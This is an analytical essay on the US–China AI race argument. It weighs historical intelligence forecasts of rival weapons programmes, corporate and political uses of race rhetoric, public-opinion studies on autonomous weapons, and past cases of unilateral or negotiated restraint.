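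Analysts who think the competition is real tend to care less about what to call it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the editors expect the race for AGI to intensify as part of a wider rivalry, and they let each contributor define "race". One of those editors, Jim Mitre, has written elsewhere with Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, that the United States and China are in five AI races at once. Probasco and her co-authors base their case on purchases, arguing that China is matching its words about military AI with "concrete steps".

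The evidence on spending is mixed. The Pentagon says that China's announced defence budget has nearly doubled since 2013, Xi Jinping's first full year in power. That is fast growth, roughly 6% a year, but below the 8% threshold that Gibler, Rider and Hutchison used for an arms race. The announced budget omits some military spending, and neither China nor the United States publishes a figure for military AI that would allow the same test. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, on AI and computing over three years, while Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI data centres in a single financial year.

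China and America are clearly competing in military AI, and their companies are competing in general-purpose models. There is no public evidence of a Chinese state crash programme to build superintelligence. A secret one is possible, but it would need enormous numbers of advanced chips, which China has trouble getting and would have trouble hiding. This could change. Rendall and his co-authors warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold, regardless of who started the idea or profits from it.

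### The same argument in Beijing

Chinese officials make the race argument about the United States. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government accused the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority" and warned that the PLA risked technological surprise and a widening gap with its rivals. The Pentagon reports that Beijing believes both American parties are committed to containing China's rise. Beijing has condemned export controls on advanced technology as an attempt to suppress its development.

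Some in the PLA want to surpass their rivals, not just catch up. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who used to work for the commission that runs the armed forces, called AI a rare opportunity to overtake competitors. Wang and colleagues report that Fu Wanjuan, a professor at a Chinese military university, wrote in 2025 of creating a new "generational gap" with the forces of developed countries. Trump's goal of a decisive and enduring advantage is much the same.

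It is easier for a Chinese officer than for an American to check the claim that rivals will proceed anyway, because Hegseth and Trump publish their strategies. In December 2025 the Pentagon said in a report that the United States did not seek to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China", which is hard to reconcile with the memorandum Trump signed six months later.

Each government says it is responding to the other. If Chinese officials mean what they say, the independence premise is at least partly false. If they would build the same weapons anyway, to take Taiwan or because Xi wants a world-class military by mid-century, their complaint about America is partly a pretext. The published documents contain evidence for both motives but don't show how much each contributes.

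A conditional version of the argument also appears in the Chinese press. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the association AI Safety Connect, made it in an October interview with the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026). His reasoning is that of the stag hunt. As long as one side refuses limits, he said, other countries have little reason to slow down alone, so China and America must first agree on what neither will do.

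Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November and said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that both sides thought humans should stay involved in military decisions. As jacquesthibs notes, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Neither government has explained how humans would stay involved when a drone loses contact with its operator.

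## How reliable have warnings about a rival's lead been?

Outsiders infer most of what they believe about Chinese military AI, so the race argument often depends on an estimate of what a rival is about to build. American officials made many such estimates about the Soviet Union, and historians can now compare them with what happened.

| Forecast | What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
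| First Soviet atomic bomb (CIA, July 1949) | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | August 1949 |
| Soviet long-range jet bombers (1955) | 800 by 1960 | 93 ever built |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles (Air Force, late 1957) | 500 by 1960 | 2 by the end of 1960 |
| The same missiles (CIA, late 1957) | 100 by 1960 | 2 by the end of 1960 |
| The same missiles (CIA, early 1960) | 36 by the end of 1960 | 2 by the end of 1960 |
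| Growth in Soviet missile forces (defence secretaries, after the missile gap) | Various | On average, at least double the forecast |
| Soviet Backfire bombers (Team B, 1976) | About 500 by early 1984 | 235 |

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later the Gaither committee secretly warned President Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Its findings leaked, and politicians began to talk about a "missile gap".

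The CIA's forecasts behind the "missile gap" were wrong by a factor of 50, and the Air Force's by a factor of 250. In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Greg Thielmann, a former Senate intelligence staffer, blames much of the error on confusing how many missiles the Soviet Union could deploy with how many it was likely to deploy. Analysts had estimated the first number, and politicians then compared it with the number of missiles the United States actually planned to deploy. This comparison would have shown a gap even between two identical countries, because the most that one side could build nearly always exceeds what the other has decided to build.

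In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the intelligence agencies had, for the first time, based their missile estimates on what the Soviets probably would do rather than what they could do. The estimates fell, and Senator Stuart Symington accused the administration of manipulating them. But confusion between "could" and "will" can't fully explain the errors, because the CIA's new estimate assumed only an "orderly" rate of production and was still 18 times too high for a date less than a year away.

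The analysts had also wrongly assumed that the Soviets wanted a lot of these missiles. The first Soviet ICBM took up to 20 hours to prepare for launch, and its launch sites were large and easy to find, so American bombers could have destroyed it on the ground. The Soviets deployed a handful and waited for better missiles.

Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, later described a secret 1961 estimate that ended the scare. In his account, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the estimate was four Soviet ICBMs against about forty American ones. A declassified estimate from that September gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet ICBMs. The United States was ahead on either count, and according to Thielmann it never had fewer ICBMs in place than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

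Ellsberg drew a much larger conclusion from the 1961 count of four Soviet ICBMs. Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, quotes him in *Are you really in a race?* as writing that it "virtually demolished" the premise that the Soviets were set on world conquest like Hitler. This seems too strong, because a country with aggressive aims might also decline to buy a bad missile. Once the Soviets had better missiles, they built them very quickly, and by about 1970 they had more ICBMs than the United States. The 1961 count was good evidence that Moscow was not then preparing a surprise attack, but poor evidence of what it would do over the next decade.

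### Bombers and the German bomb

The missile gap followed a similar scare about bombers. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, ten of the new M-4 jet bombers flew past the crowd, turned around out of sight and came back with eight more. Western observers thought they had seen 28, and analysts projected that the Soviets would have 800 by 1960. A year later an American U-2 spy plane photographed 30 of the bombers at a single airfield. Analysts multiplied 30 by the number of Soviet bomber bases, but the plane had photographed the whole fleet.

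The United States built more than 2,000 B-47 bombers and nearly 750 B-52s, partly in response. The M-4 turned out to lack the range to attack much of the United States and return home.

The U-2's photographs were accurate, but the mistake was assuming that the other bases looked the same. Anyone who judges China's armed forces from a few thousand published requests for bids, or its AI industry from one impressive model, can make the same mistake.

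The fear of a German atomic bomb had more serious consequences. Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the refugee physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt about what the discovery might lead to. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. At its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of America's national income.

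By then Germany had dropped out of the race to build a bomb. Its leaders decided against a crash programme in June 1942. At the time, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and German factories needed the labour and raw materials for other weapons. Belfield adds that Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading scientist, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

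Belfield thinks the American programme may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, but this is a guess because it depends on what a peacetime Congress would have funded. He also says that Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project greatly shortened the Soviet Union's path to a bomb, and the evidence for this is better. America's race against Germany, which had stopped pursuing a bomb, therefore helped the Soviet Union catch up.

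### When the warnings were too mild

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. In July, the CIA had given mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, had expected the Soviets to need up to 20 years. Both forecasts underestimated the Soviets, the opposite of the error in the missile gap.

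Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, found that underestimates had become routine by the 1960s. In 1974 he published two articles against the popular theory that the Pentagon always exaggerated Soviet strength and then overreacted to its own exaggerations. His method was simple:

1. He went through the annual presentations that two defence secretaries had made to Congress.
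2. He picked out the forecasts about Soviet offensive forces that went beyond what anyone could yet observe, such as missiles whose deployment had not visibly begun. There were 51.
3. He compared each forecast with the number the Soviets eventually deployed.

Wohlstetter reports in *Rivals, But No "Race"* that the Soviets deployed more than the middle of the secretary's predicted range in 49 of the 51 cases (96%), and more than the top of the range in 42 (82%). On average, their missile forces grew by at least twice as much as the secretaries had predicted.

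Chance can't plausibly explain such a lopsided result, but the 51 forecasts are not independent. A secretary who underestimated one Soviet building programme would probably do so again the next year, and for related weapons. The figures also cover only one rival, during an unusually fast build-up. They disprove the claim that the Pentagon always overestimates, but they are too narrow to show that it usually underestimates.

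Wohlstetter also argued that even a correct warning does not determine the response. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of the 1960s, gave the growth of Soviet missile forces as a reason not to build a large missile defence for American cities. Expecting less from a rival can also lead to more spending. The United States spent heavily on air defences in the 1950s partly because planners thought that Soviet ICBMs would not arrive before the late 1960s. Both cases fit Glaser's view that the existence of a rival's programme does not settle whether to match it.

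Western agencies also failed for years to grasp the size of the biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union hid after signing the 1972 treaty against such weapons. Belfield writes that, at the same time, Moscow wrongly assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

Wohlstetter's work helped bring about a 1976 experiment in which the CIA let panels of outside critics challenge its view of the Soviet Union. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet aims, now known as Team B, and most of its members already thought the CIA was too relaxed about the Soviet Union. Team B forecast more than twice as many Backfire bombers as the Soviet Union turned out to have. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat who studied the records after their release, found that nearly all of Team B's criticisms were wrong and that its specific corrections always made the danger look larger.

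Pipes maintained that Team B had been right about the main question, because Soviet commanders did plan to fight and win a nuclear war. The political scientist Richard Betts replied that hardly anyone had denied this. The dispute was over whether Soviet leaders wanted such a war, and plenty of evidence suggested that they were anxious to avoid it. Similarly, the requests by China's armed forces for AI at every stage of an attack show how they would like to fight, but not whether they intend to start a war.

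### Are the famous false alarms a fair sample?

Critics of the race argument often cite the missile gap and the German bomb, which people remember partly because the errors were so large. Correct warnings seldom get names like these. For months before February 2022, American officials warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and many Europeans doubted them until it happened. Belfield set out to collect mistaken races, and he concedes that some estimates erred in the other direction and others were right. We can't use a list compiled that way to estimate what share of warnings are false.

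Wohlstetter's series is a better sample because he counted every forecast of a certain type instead of choosing the memorable ones. Nobody appears to have done the same for warnings about rivals' technology in general. It would be hard, since many estimates are still secret and a strong response to a warning may deter what the warning predicted.

The errors seem to alternate between overestimates and underestimates. American officials overestimated Soviet missiles in the late 1950s, were embarrassed, and then underestimated them for years. Dividing every estimate by ten to correct for the missile gap would have given very inaccurate results by 1970. Wohlstetter exposed the underestimates, and Team B then erred in the other direction. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was more advanced than Western agencies had thought. In 2002 the same agencies judged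 that Iraq was rebuilding a programme it had abandoned. A few cases don't prove a rule, but they suggest that analysts may overcorrect for their last mistake.

Some warnings are right about what a rival will do but wrong about when. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld concluded that several countries with young missile programmes could develop and deploy ICBMs within five years. North Korea first tested one in 2017. In 1999 US intelligence agencies highlighted the possibility that Iran could test an ICBM in the second half of the following decade, but Iran did not. Timing matters a great deal to the race argument because a rival's eventual success is a reason to prepare, but becomes a reason to skip tests only when it is expected soon.

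### Acting on a false alarm

A decision can be reasonable even if the warning behind it proves false. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability p that its rival is building a weapon. Acting on the warning prevents a loss of L if the warning is true and wastes C if it is false. Acting is worthwhile on average when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means p is greater than C/(C + L). If the loss would be nine times the waste, acting is worthwhile on average at any probability above 10%.

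A Nazi monopoly on the atomic bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of one justified an enormous project. That supports the Bulletin's defence of the scientists who pressed for the project, although Einstein and Szilard both came to regret their part in it.

The estimated chance that a rival is ahead can fall as evidence comes in, but the programmes it justified have sometimes continued. In November 1944 American investigators went through the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, because he had joined it out of fear of a German bomb. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and in August 1945 the United States used the bomb against Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme. Similarly, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara knew within weeks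 of taking office in 1961 that there was no Soviet lead in missiles, but the United States still deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles.

How much evidence a warning needs also depends on the response it is used to justify. In 1957 the Gaither committee worried that Soviet missiles could destroy American bombers on their runways. Dispersing the bombers and keeping some of them on alert was fairly cheap and would have been useful even if the Soviets had only a few missiles, so it took much less evidence to justify than building hundreds of missiles. Better intelligence is cheaper still, and the U-2 and the first spy satellites did more to settle whether there was a missile gap than building more missiles could have.

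For AI, C includes wasted money, but also the danger that a hurried government may cause accidents or provoke the race it feared by frightening its rival. If those dangers tripled C in the example above, the government would need a probability of 25% instead of 10% before acting. People who expect the leader in AI to dominate the world permanently will reply that L is vastly larger too. They may be right, but they need to defend that expectation, because their argument depends mostly on it. The same expectation would also justify a crash programme on almost no evidence that anyone else had one.

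### Why the estimates go wrong

Secrecy gives bad estimates time to spread. The U-2's photographs gave Eisenhower good reason to doubt the missile gap, but he would not publish them because the flights broke international law. The Soviets had tracked the planes from the first flight, so secrecy mainly kept the evidence from American voters. Secrecy also makes a claim hard to refute. Curtis LeMay, a senior Air Force general, argued that the missing missiles were in places the U-2 had not photographed. No one could rule that out until satellites photographed nearly the entire Soviet Union in 1961.

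Those who make the estimates may also gain from them. The Air Force would operate most of the new American missiles, and it consistently gave the highest figures for Soviet ones, though Thielmann cautions that nobody can be sure of its motives. He describes a similar problem in later decades, when companies the government hired to assess foreign missile defences could also win contracts to defeat them.

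Rivals also have reasons to mislead. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he answered that the number hardly mattered, and that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power." His bluff gave the Americans a reason to build more missiles. A weaker state that wants to deter an attack will often boast like this, while one that hopes to finish a weapon undisturbed will hide it, as Stalin did with his bomb. Outsiders who don't know which a rival is doing can't tell whether to raise or lower their estimates.

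In elections, opposition candidates gain by saying that the government has let a rival get ahead. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1958 and again in 1960, when he said on television that the Soviets were going to be ahead in the decisive weapons of the early 1960s. Eisenhower had arranged intelligence briefings for him in July 1960. Historians still disagree about whether Kennedy believed the higher Air Force figures or found them too useful to give up. Governments have the opposite incentive, to say that all is well, which might help to explain why defence secretaries gave Congress the low forecasts that Wohlstetter later collected.

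### Who gains from talk of an AI race?

All of these pressures exist in AI. Developers keep their best models secret, companies on both sides boast, and politicians of both American parties campaign on beating China. The people who know most about the technology also tend to have the most money at stake.

In March 2025, OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and complained in the same document that a patchwork of state laws could slow American companies down. Google described a "global AI competition" and asked Congress to override state laws on the most advanced models. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a paper by the law professor Gilad Abiri, argues that the idea of sacrificing regulation to win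 the race survives because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

Before that, companies had used the argument in disputes over monopolies and privacy, according to AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023). A year after Mark Zuckerberg prepared his line about China for the Senate, his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, said that people worried about the power of American technology companies should remember that the Chinese ones were not going to be broken up. In September 2021 twelve former national security officials signed a letter warning that new competition laws could help China. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

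Advising on the race and profiting from it sometimes overlap. Eric Schmidt, who chaired the government's commission on AI and founded the company behind the Hornet drone, also founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private group that carries on the commission's work. In September 2022 SCSP warned that America was "perilously and unwittingly close to ceding" its position. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later, and American companies have had the best models ever since. In May 2024 Schmidt erred the other way, putting the United States two or three years ahead of China when Chinese models lagged by about seven months on average. His interests hadn't changed, which suggests that interests alone are a poor guide to how someone will be wrong.

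A speaker with an interest in the outcome may still be right. During the missile gap, the Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for money, which gave them a motive to play the threat down, yet their lower estimates were much closer to the truth. OpenAI's warning that Chinese companies were catching up was also correct. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in 13 months. He uses them to argue that no lead will last long enough to be worth the sacrifice, but they are equally good evidence that the competitor is real.

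Critics of these warnings have interests too. The AI Now Institute campaigns against the power of large technology companies, and the Arms Control Association campaigns for arms control, so it helps both groups make their case when a threat turns out to be small.

A speaker's interest is a good reason to give less weight to their word, but not to ignore evidence that others can check. A threat can also be real without justifying the proposed remedy. Even if everything Zuckerberg feared about Chinese companies was true, it would still be unclear whether one large Facebook would compete with them better than several smaller companies. In July 2021 President Biden used the same threat, the rise of foreign monopolies, to argue for the opposite policy of more competition at home. OpenAI would presumably prefer fewer state laws whether or not China was close behind, and its warning about 2030 adds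 little to the case for that remedy.

Some of the factual claims in these disputes are easy to test. Chinese companies do face rules, although lobbyists often imply that they face none. China limits how businesses use face recognition, and Beijing fined Alibaba a record sum in 2021 under its competition law. But Abiri notes that in 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license every generative AI service, apparently to help the industry, while keeping strict controls on content. So American companies have a point when they say that China lightens some rules in order to compete.

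Claims about superintelligence are much harder to test. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas became popular among American officials after the release of ChatGPT: AI that could match people at most tasks was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got it first would dominate for good. Anyone who accepts all three will feel that waiting for evidence is too dangerous. LeMay's claim about missiles in unphotographed places put his listeners in the same position, but photographs could eventually settle it.

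### How the claim affects public opinion

Politicians repeat claims about an arms race partly because they persuade voters. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, tested this in two survey experiments on Americans, published in 2016. Among people who read no scenario, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support for developing the weapons was significantly higher among people who read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. According to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz later told students that people's moral qualms "go away" if adversaries already have the technology.

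Charli Carpenter, a political scientist whose own survey had found that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons, thought the experiment was biased. In *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, she objected that Horowitz had tested reasons to favour the weapons, such as protecting American soldiers, but not fears of malfunctions or civilian deaths. He had also used a convenience sample, which need not resemble the country as a whole. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he wanted to know how the public responds to the kinds of argument politicians make, not to measure its conscience. He expected negative scenarios to increase opposition.

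Carpenter has the better case about what people believe when nobody is trying to persuade them, but Horowitz's question is the relevant one for the race argument. His respondents did not ask for proof that rivals were building anything, so an official who makes the claim can expect to gain support whether or not it is true.

A larger poll found a similar shift nine years later. Gallup and SCSP, Schmidt's group, surveyed 3,128 American adults in the spring of 2025. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% opposed it, almost the same as Horowitz's starting figures. When the question supposed that another country was developing them first, support rose to 53%, and strong support rose from 12% to 25%. Gallup seems to have asked everyone both questions instead of randomly assigning one to each person, so the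 second question may have prompted some people to change their answers. SCSP promotes the idea of a race and so had reason to welcome the result, but the result agrees with Horowitz's experiment, in which SCSP had no part.

The most direct test of the message about China, reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, found instead that it barely changed anyone's views. In 2018 researchers at what is now the Centre for the Governance of AI randomly assigned Americans to read one of three short news articles, or none. One argued that the United States must invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. One of these quoted Elon Musk, and the other quoted Stephen Hawking on the good of humanity. Musk's warning reduced agreement with spending more on military AI by 27%, while Hawking's had little effect.

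The article about staying ahead may have failed because everyone in the survey, including those who read no article, had first been told that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so hearing it again may have added little. If so, the experiment measured the effect of repeating the race claim, whereas Horowitz measured the effect of introducing it. The survey also asked each person to rate the AI research of one country, chosen at random. Among those asked about China, 45% rated its research above average, compared with 36% of those asked about the United States, which was ahead by most measures at the time.

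No one appears to have published a newer randomised test of the message about racing China, but two recent studies come close. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026. People with hawkish foreign policy views were more favourable to military AI. To the researchers' surprise, so were people who saw greater risks in AI. They suggest that some people may see a dangerous technology as one their country must have. Because this was a survey and not an experiment, it can't show that fear of AI causes support for military AI.

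The other study was an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support in similar ways across the four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. A frightening opponent is apparently not enough to change people's minds about using these weapons. Horowitz and Gallup had instead asked whether to develop a weapon that others were developing.

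Support also depends on what the alternative is. In a 2026 poll by ITIF, a think tank that generally favours the technology industry, only 21% of Americans wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons. But 71% wanted to research and develop them to understand them and defend against enemies, even if the country chose not to deploy them. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that a majority of voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Yet in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 Americans rated the importance of their country leading the world in AI at least six out of ten. People can hold both views if they want their country to lead but don't want to give up stricter rules to achieve it.

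In the summer of 2025, CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the strongest arguments on both sides, which experts from each side had checked. Afterwards, 74% wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% a year earlier. Republicans and Democrats differed by only two points. Enforcement addresses the fear that rivals will go ahead anyway, which may be why so many people who would match a rival's weapons would also agree to ban them.

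## What happened when states held back?

The independence premise, that a rival will proceed whatever one's own side does, is easiest to test when one side stops, as happened in six well-known cases. These are too few to show how often restraint works, and well-known cases may not be typical, but their differences help explain why it sometimes does.

| Restraint | Did the rival follow? | Could anyone check? | What did it cost? |
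|---|---|---|---|
| US gives up biological weapons, 1969 | It signed a ban, then cheated on a huge scale | No | Probably little |
| US closes its codebreaking office, 1929 | No | No | Little, because the army and navy carried on |
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | Mostly, until Japan left in 1936 | Yes, for large ships | Weaker bases in the Pacific |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Yes, for almost three years | Yes, except for small underground tests | A slow start when Soviet tests resumed |
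| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Yes, within days, but incompletely | Barely | Little |
| Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | Apparently | No | Little |

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The historical example that best supports the race argument began on 25 November 1969, when President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks without waiting for Moscow to agree. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes what the army had to give up: a laboratory in Maryland, an open-air test site in Utah, and a factory in Arkansas that made the agents and loaded them into bombs and spray tanks.

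At first the Soviet government seemed to follow. It had refused to discuss a ban on biological weapons separately from one on chemical weapons, but dropped that objection in March 1971. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. At the same time it was beginning a massive expansion of its own programme, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' review of a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas.

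Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker. Leitenberg's testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), puts the programme at 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a large military test site. FAS's *Biological Weapons* counts fewer laboratories but estimates that they employed 25,000 to 32,000 people at the peak. Some of the agents were intended for long-range missiles.

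Nobody could check whether states were complying, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected in October 1989. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, says the Soviet Union and then Russia violated the convention for "nearly two decades", most of which had passed by the time he defected.

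Soviet leaders therefore expanded their programme just after their main rival had closed its own, as the independence premise predicts. But Moscow may have doubted that the Americans had stopped, because American intelligence had fed it false reports of secret weapons work. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that this disinformation, though "patently counterproductive", did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. His conclusion deserves weight, but most of the insiders who have talked came from the civilian side of the programme and had no access to the highest-level decisions.

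It is much harder to show that stopping made the United States less secure. American biological weapons would not have protected anyone from Soviet ones, though vaccines, masks and detectors might have, and the convention allows those. Nixon expected nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and they would have done so at least as well as anthrax. His scientific advisers also worried that poorer countries were learning from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, and stopping reduced that danger whatever Moscow did.

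The side that held back may have understood the threat less well as a result. Scientists who no longer make a weapon can lose their sense of what a rival could do with it, and officials have a reason to relax once a treaty is signed. But better intelligence and more defensive research would have fixed that without an arsenal. The rival did proceed anyway, and the side that held back still seems to have lost little, because proceeding did not give the rival the advantage that the argument assumes.

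### Codebreaking

From 1919 the State Department and the army paid for a codebreaking office, later known as the Black Chamber. Its staff read Japan's telegrams during the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, so the American negotiators knew how small a fleet Tokyo would accept. In 1929 Henry Stimson, the new secretary of state, withdrew his department's money because, as he later explained, "gentlemen do not read each other's mail", and the office closed.

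Other governments kept breaking codes. Stimson had not asked them to stop, and he could not have checked whether they had, because foreigners could not see codebreakers at work in Tokyo or Berlin.

Stimson's closure of the Black Chamber, an American codebreaking office, did little harm, mainly because the United States barely stopped breaking codes. The army had already planned to take over the work, and it gave the office's files to a new unit under William Friedman. The navy's codebreakers never paused. In 1940 Friedman's team broke Purple, Japan's main diplomatic cipher, and Stimson, by then secretary of war, relied on the results. Herbert Yardley, who had run the Black Chamber, probably did more damage than Stimson by publishing a bestseller about it in 1931, when he was out of work. Japan then improved its codes.

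If the army and navy had stopped too, the United States would have entered the war knowing far less about Japan and would have gained nothing in return. That is a good argument for spying on foreign governments, whether or not they spy back. The United States also held back when it ended its bulk phone records programme in 2015, and nobody expected a rival to do the same.

### Warships and nuclear tests

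In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to keep their battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy, and to build almost no new battleships for ten years. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, had opened the negotiations by offering to scrap 30 American ships, half of them still under construction. A battleship took years to build in a yard that foreign attachés could watch, so large-scale cheating was hardly possible.

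The three navies mostly kept to the limits on battleships. They competed in cruisers instead, because the treaty limited their size but not their number, until a second treaty in London in 1930 limited the number too. Japan built some cruisers heavier than it declared. In 1934 it announced that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

Under the 1922 treaty the United States promised not to strengthen its bases in Guam and the Philippines, which made them harder to defend when Japan attacked in 1941. The American fleet also fell below its permitted size, but this was because Congress chose not to pay for more ships. Since Congress was unwilling to outbuild Japan, the treaties may well have limited Japan's navy more than America's. They caused political trouble in Tokyo, where many naval officers considered the ratio a humiliation. A nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi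 Osachi, a few months after his government signed the London treaty.

For more than a decade, the number of battleships Japan built depended on what the other states agreed to do. The premise that a rival will proceed anyway was false during those years, and became much more accurate once militarists controlled Japanese policy. Anyone who applies it to a rival needs to ask who governs that country and whether their own side's conduct helps those leaders stay in power.

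The pause in nuclear testing was shorter and less formal. In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a ban, though none of them had signed a commitment to stop. The Soviets set off two more bombs in the first days of November and then none for almost three years. Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere by collecting radioactive dust, but small underground tests were easy to miss, and the talks stalled over inspections. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

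On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, and it carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the most powerful bomb in history. It must have spent months preparing while its diplomats were still negotiating. The United States carried out an underground test within two weeks but did not begin a large series in the atmosphere until the following April. This is the best evidence that a rival can use a pause to prepare. But the delay did not threaten America's large lead in warheads, and the Soviets could not hide the tests for even a day. In 1963 the same three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They did not ban underground tests, which they could not reliably detect.

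### Restraint without inspectors

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its land-based short-range nuclear weapons and remove those on its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two countries withdrew thousands of warheads without a treaty or inspections. By contrast, the treaty on long-range weapons that they had signed that July had taken nine years to negotiate.

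Gorbachev had his own reasons to agree. A failed coup in August had shown how weak his government was, and he and Bush both feared that it might lose control of Soviet warheads. But Bush's announcement made it easier for him to act, and the speed of his reply is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the independence premise.

Russia later fell short of its promises, as American officials complained, but outsiders could not measure by how much. *A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023) puts Russia's stock of shorter-range nuclear weapons at around 2,000, compared with about 200 American bombs. The paper cites this gap as evidence that rivals do not simply match each other, since the United States has been content to leave it open for decades. That suggests Russia's failure to keep its promises in full did the United States little harm. The American army would have had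 little use for nuclear artillery shells in a reunified Germany anyway.

In October 1995 states agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Earlier that year a Chinese company had advertised a portable laser, the ZM-87, for injuring enemy soldiers' eyes, and the American army was about to buy a laser that critics said would blind people too. The Pentagon cancelled its project, and China appears to have stopped making the ZM-87 a few years later.

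The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors either, but armies do not seem to have fielded these weapons in any numbers. They gave up little by complying, because they kept the lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or temporarily dazzle a driver, and a rifle stops a soldier more reliably than a laser aimed at the eyes. Armies might have abandoned blinding lasers without a treaty, so the case counts only slightly against the independence premise.

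### Do rivals respond to each other at all?

Some researchers have tested the action-reaction model, which holds that each side in an arms competition builds mainly in response to the other. They looked at decades of weapons building instead of single decisions.

Costlow and colleagues describe two such studies that were secret at the time. In the first, finished in 1973, Fritz Ermarth and Thomas Wolfe of RAND found that American and Soviet forces had influenced each other only occasionally and slowly, and that the responses varied so much that "no general theory or model of interaction covers them satisfactorily". Defense Secretary James Schlesinger then commissioned an official history of the competition, which Ernest May, John Steinbruner and Wolfe completed in 1981 with access to a large classified database. They concluded that the two sides seldom imitated each other. Each responded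 selectively and late, and budgets, technology and the preferences of its own armed services shaped the result.

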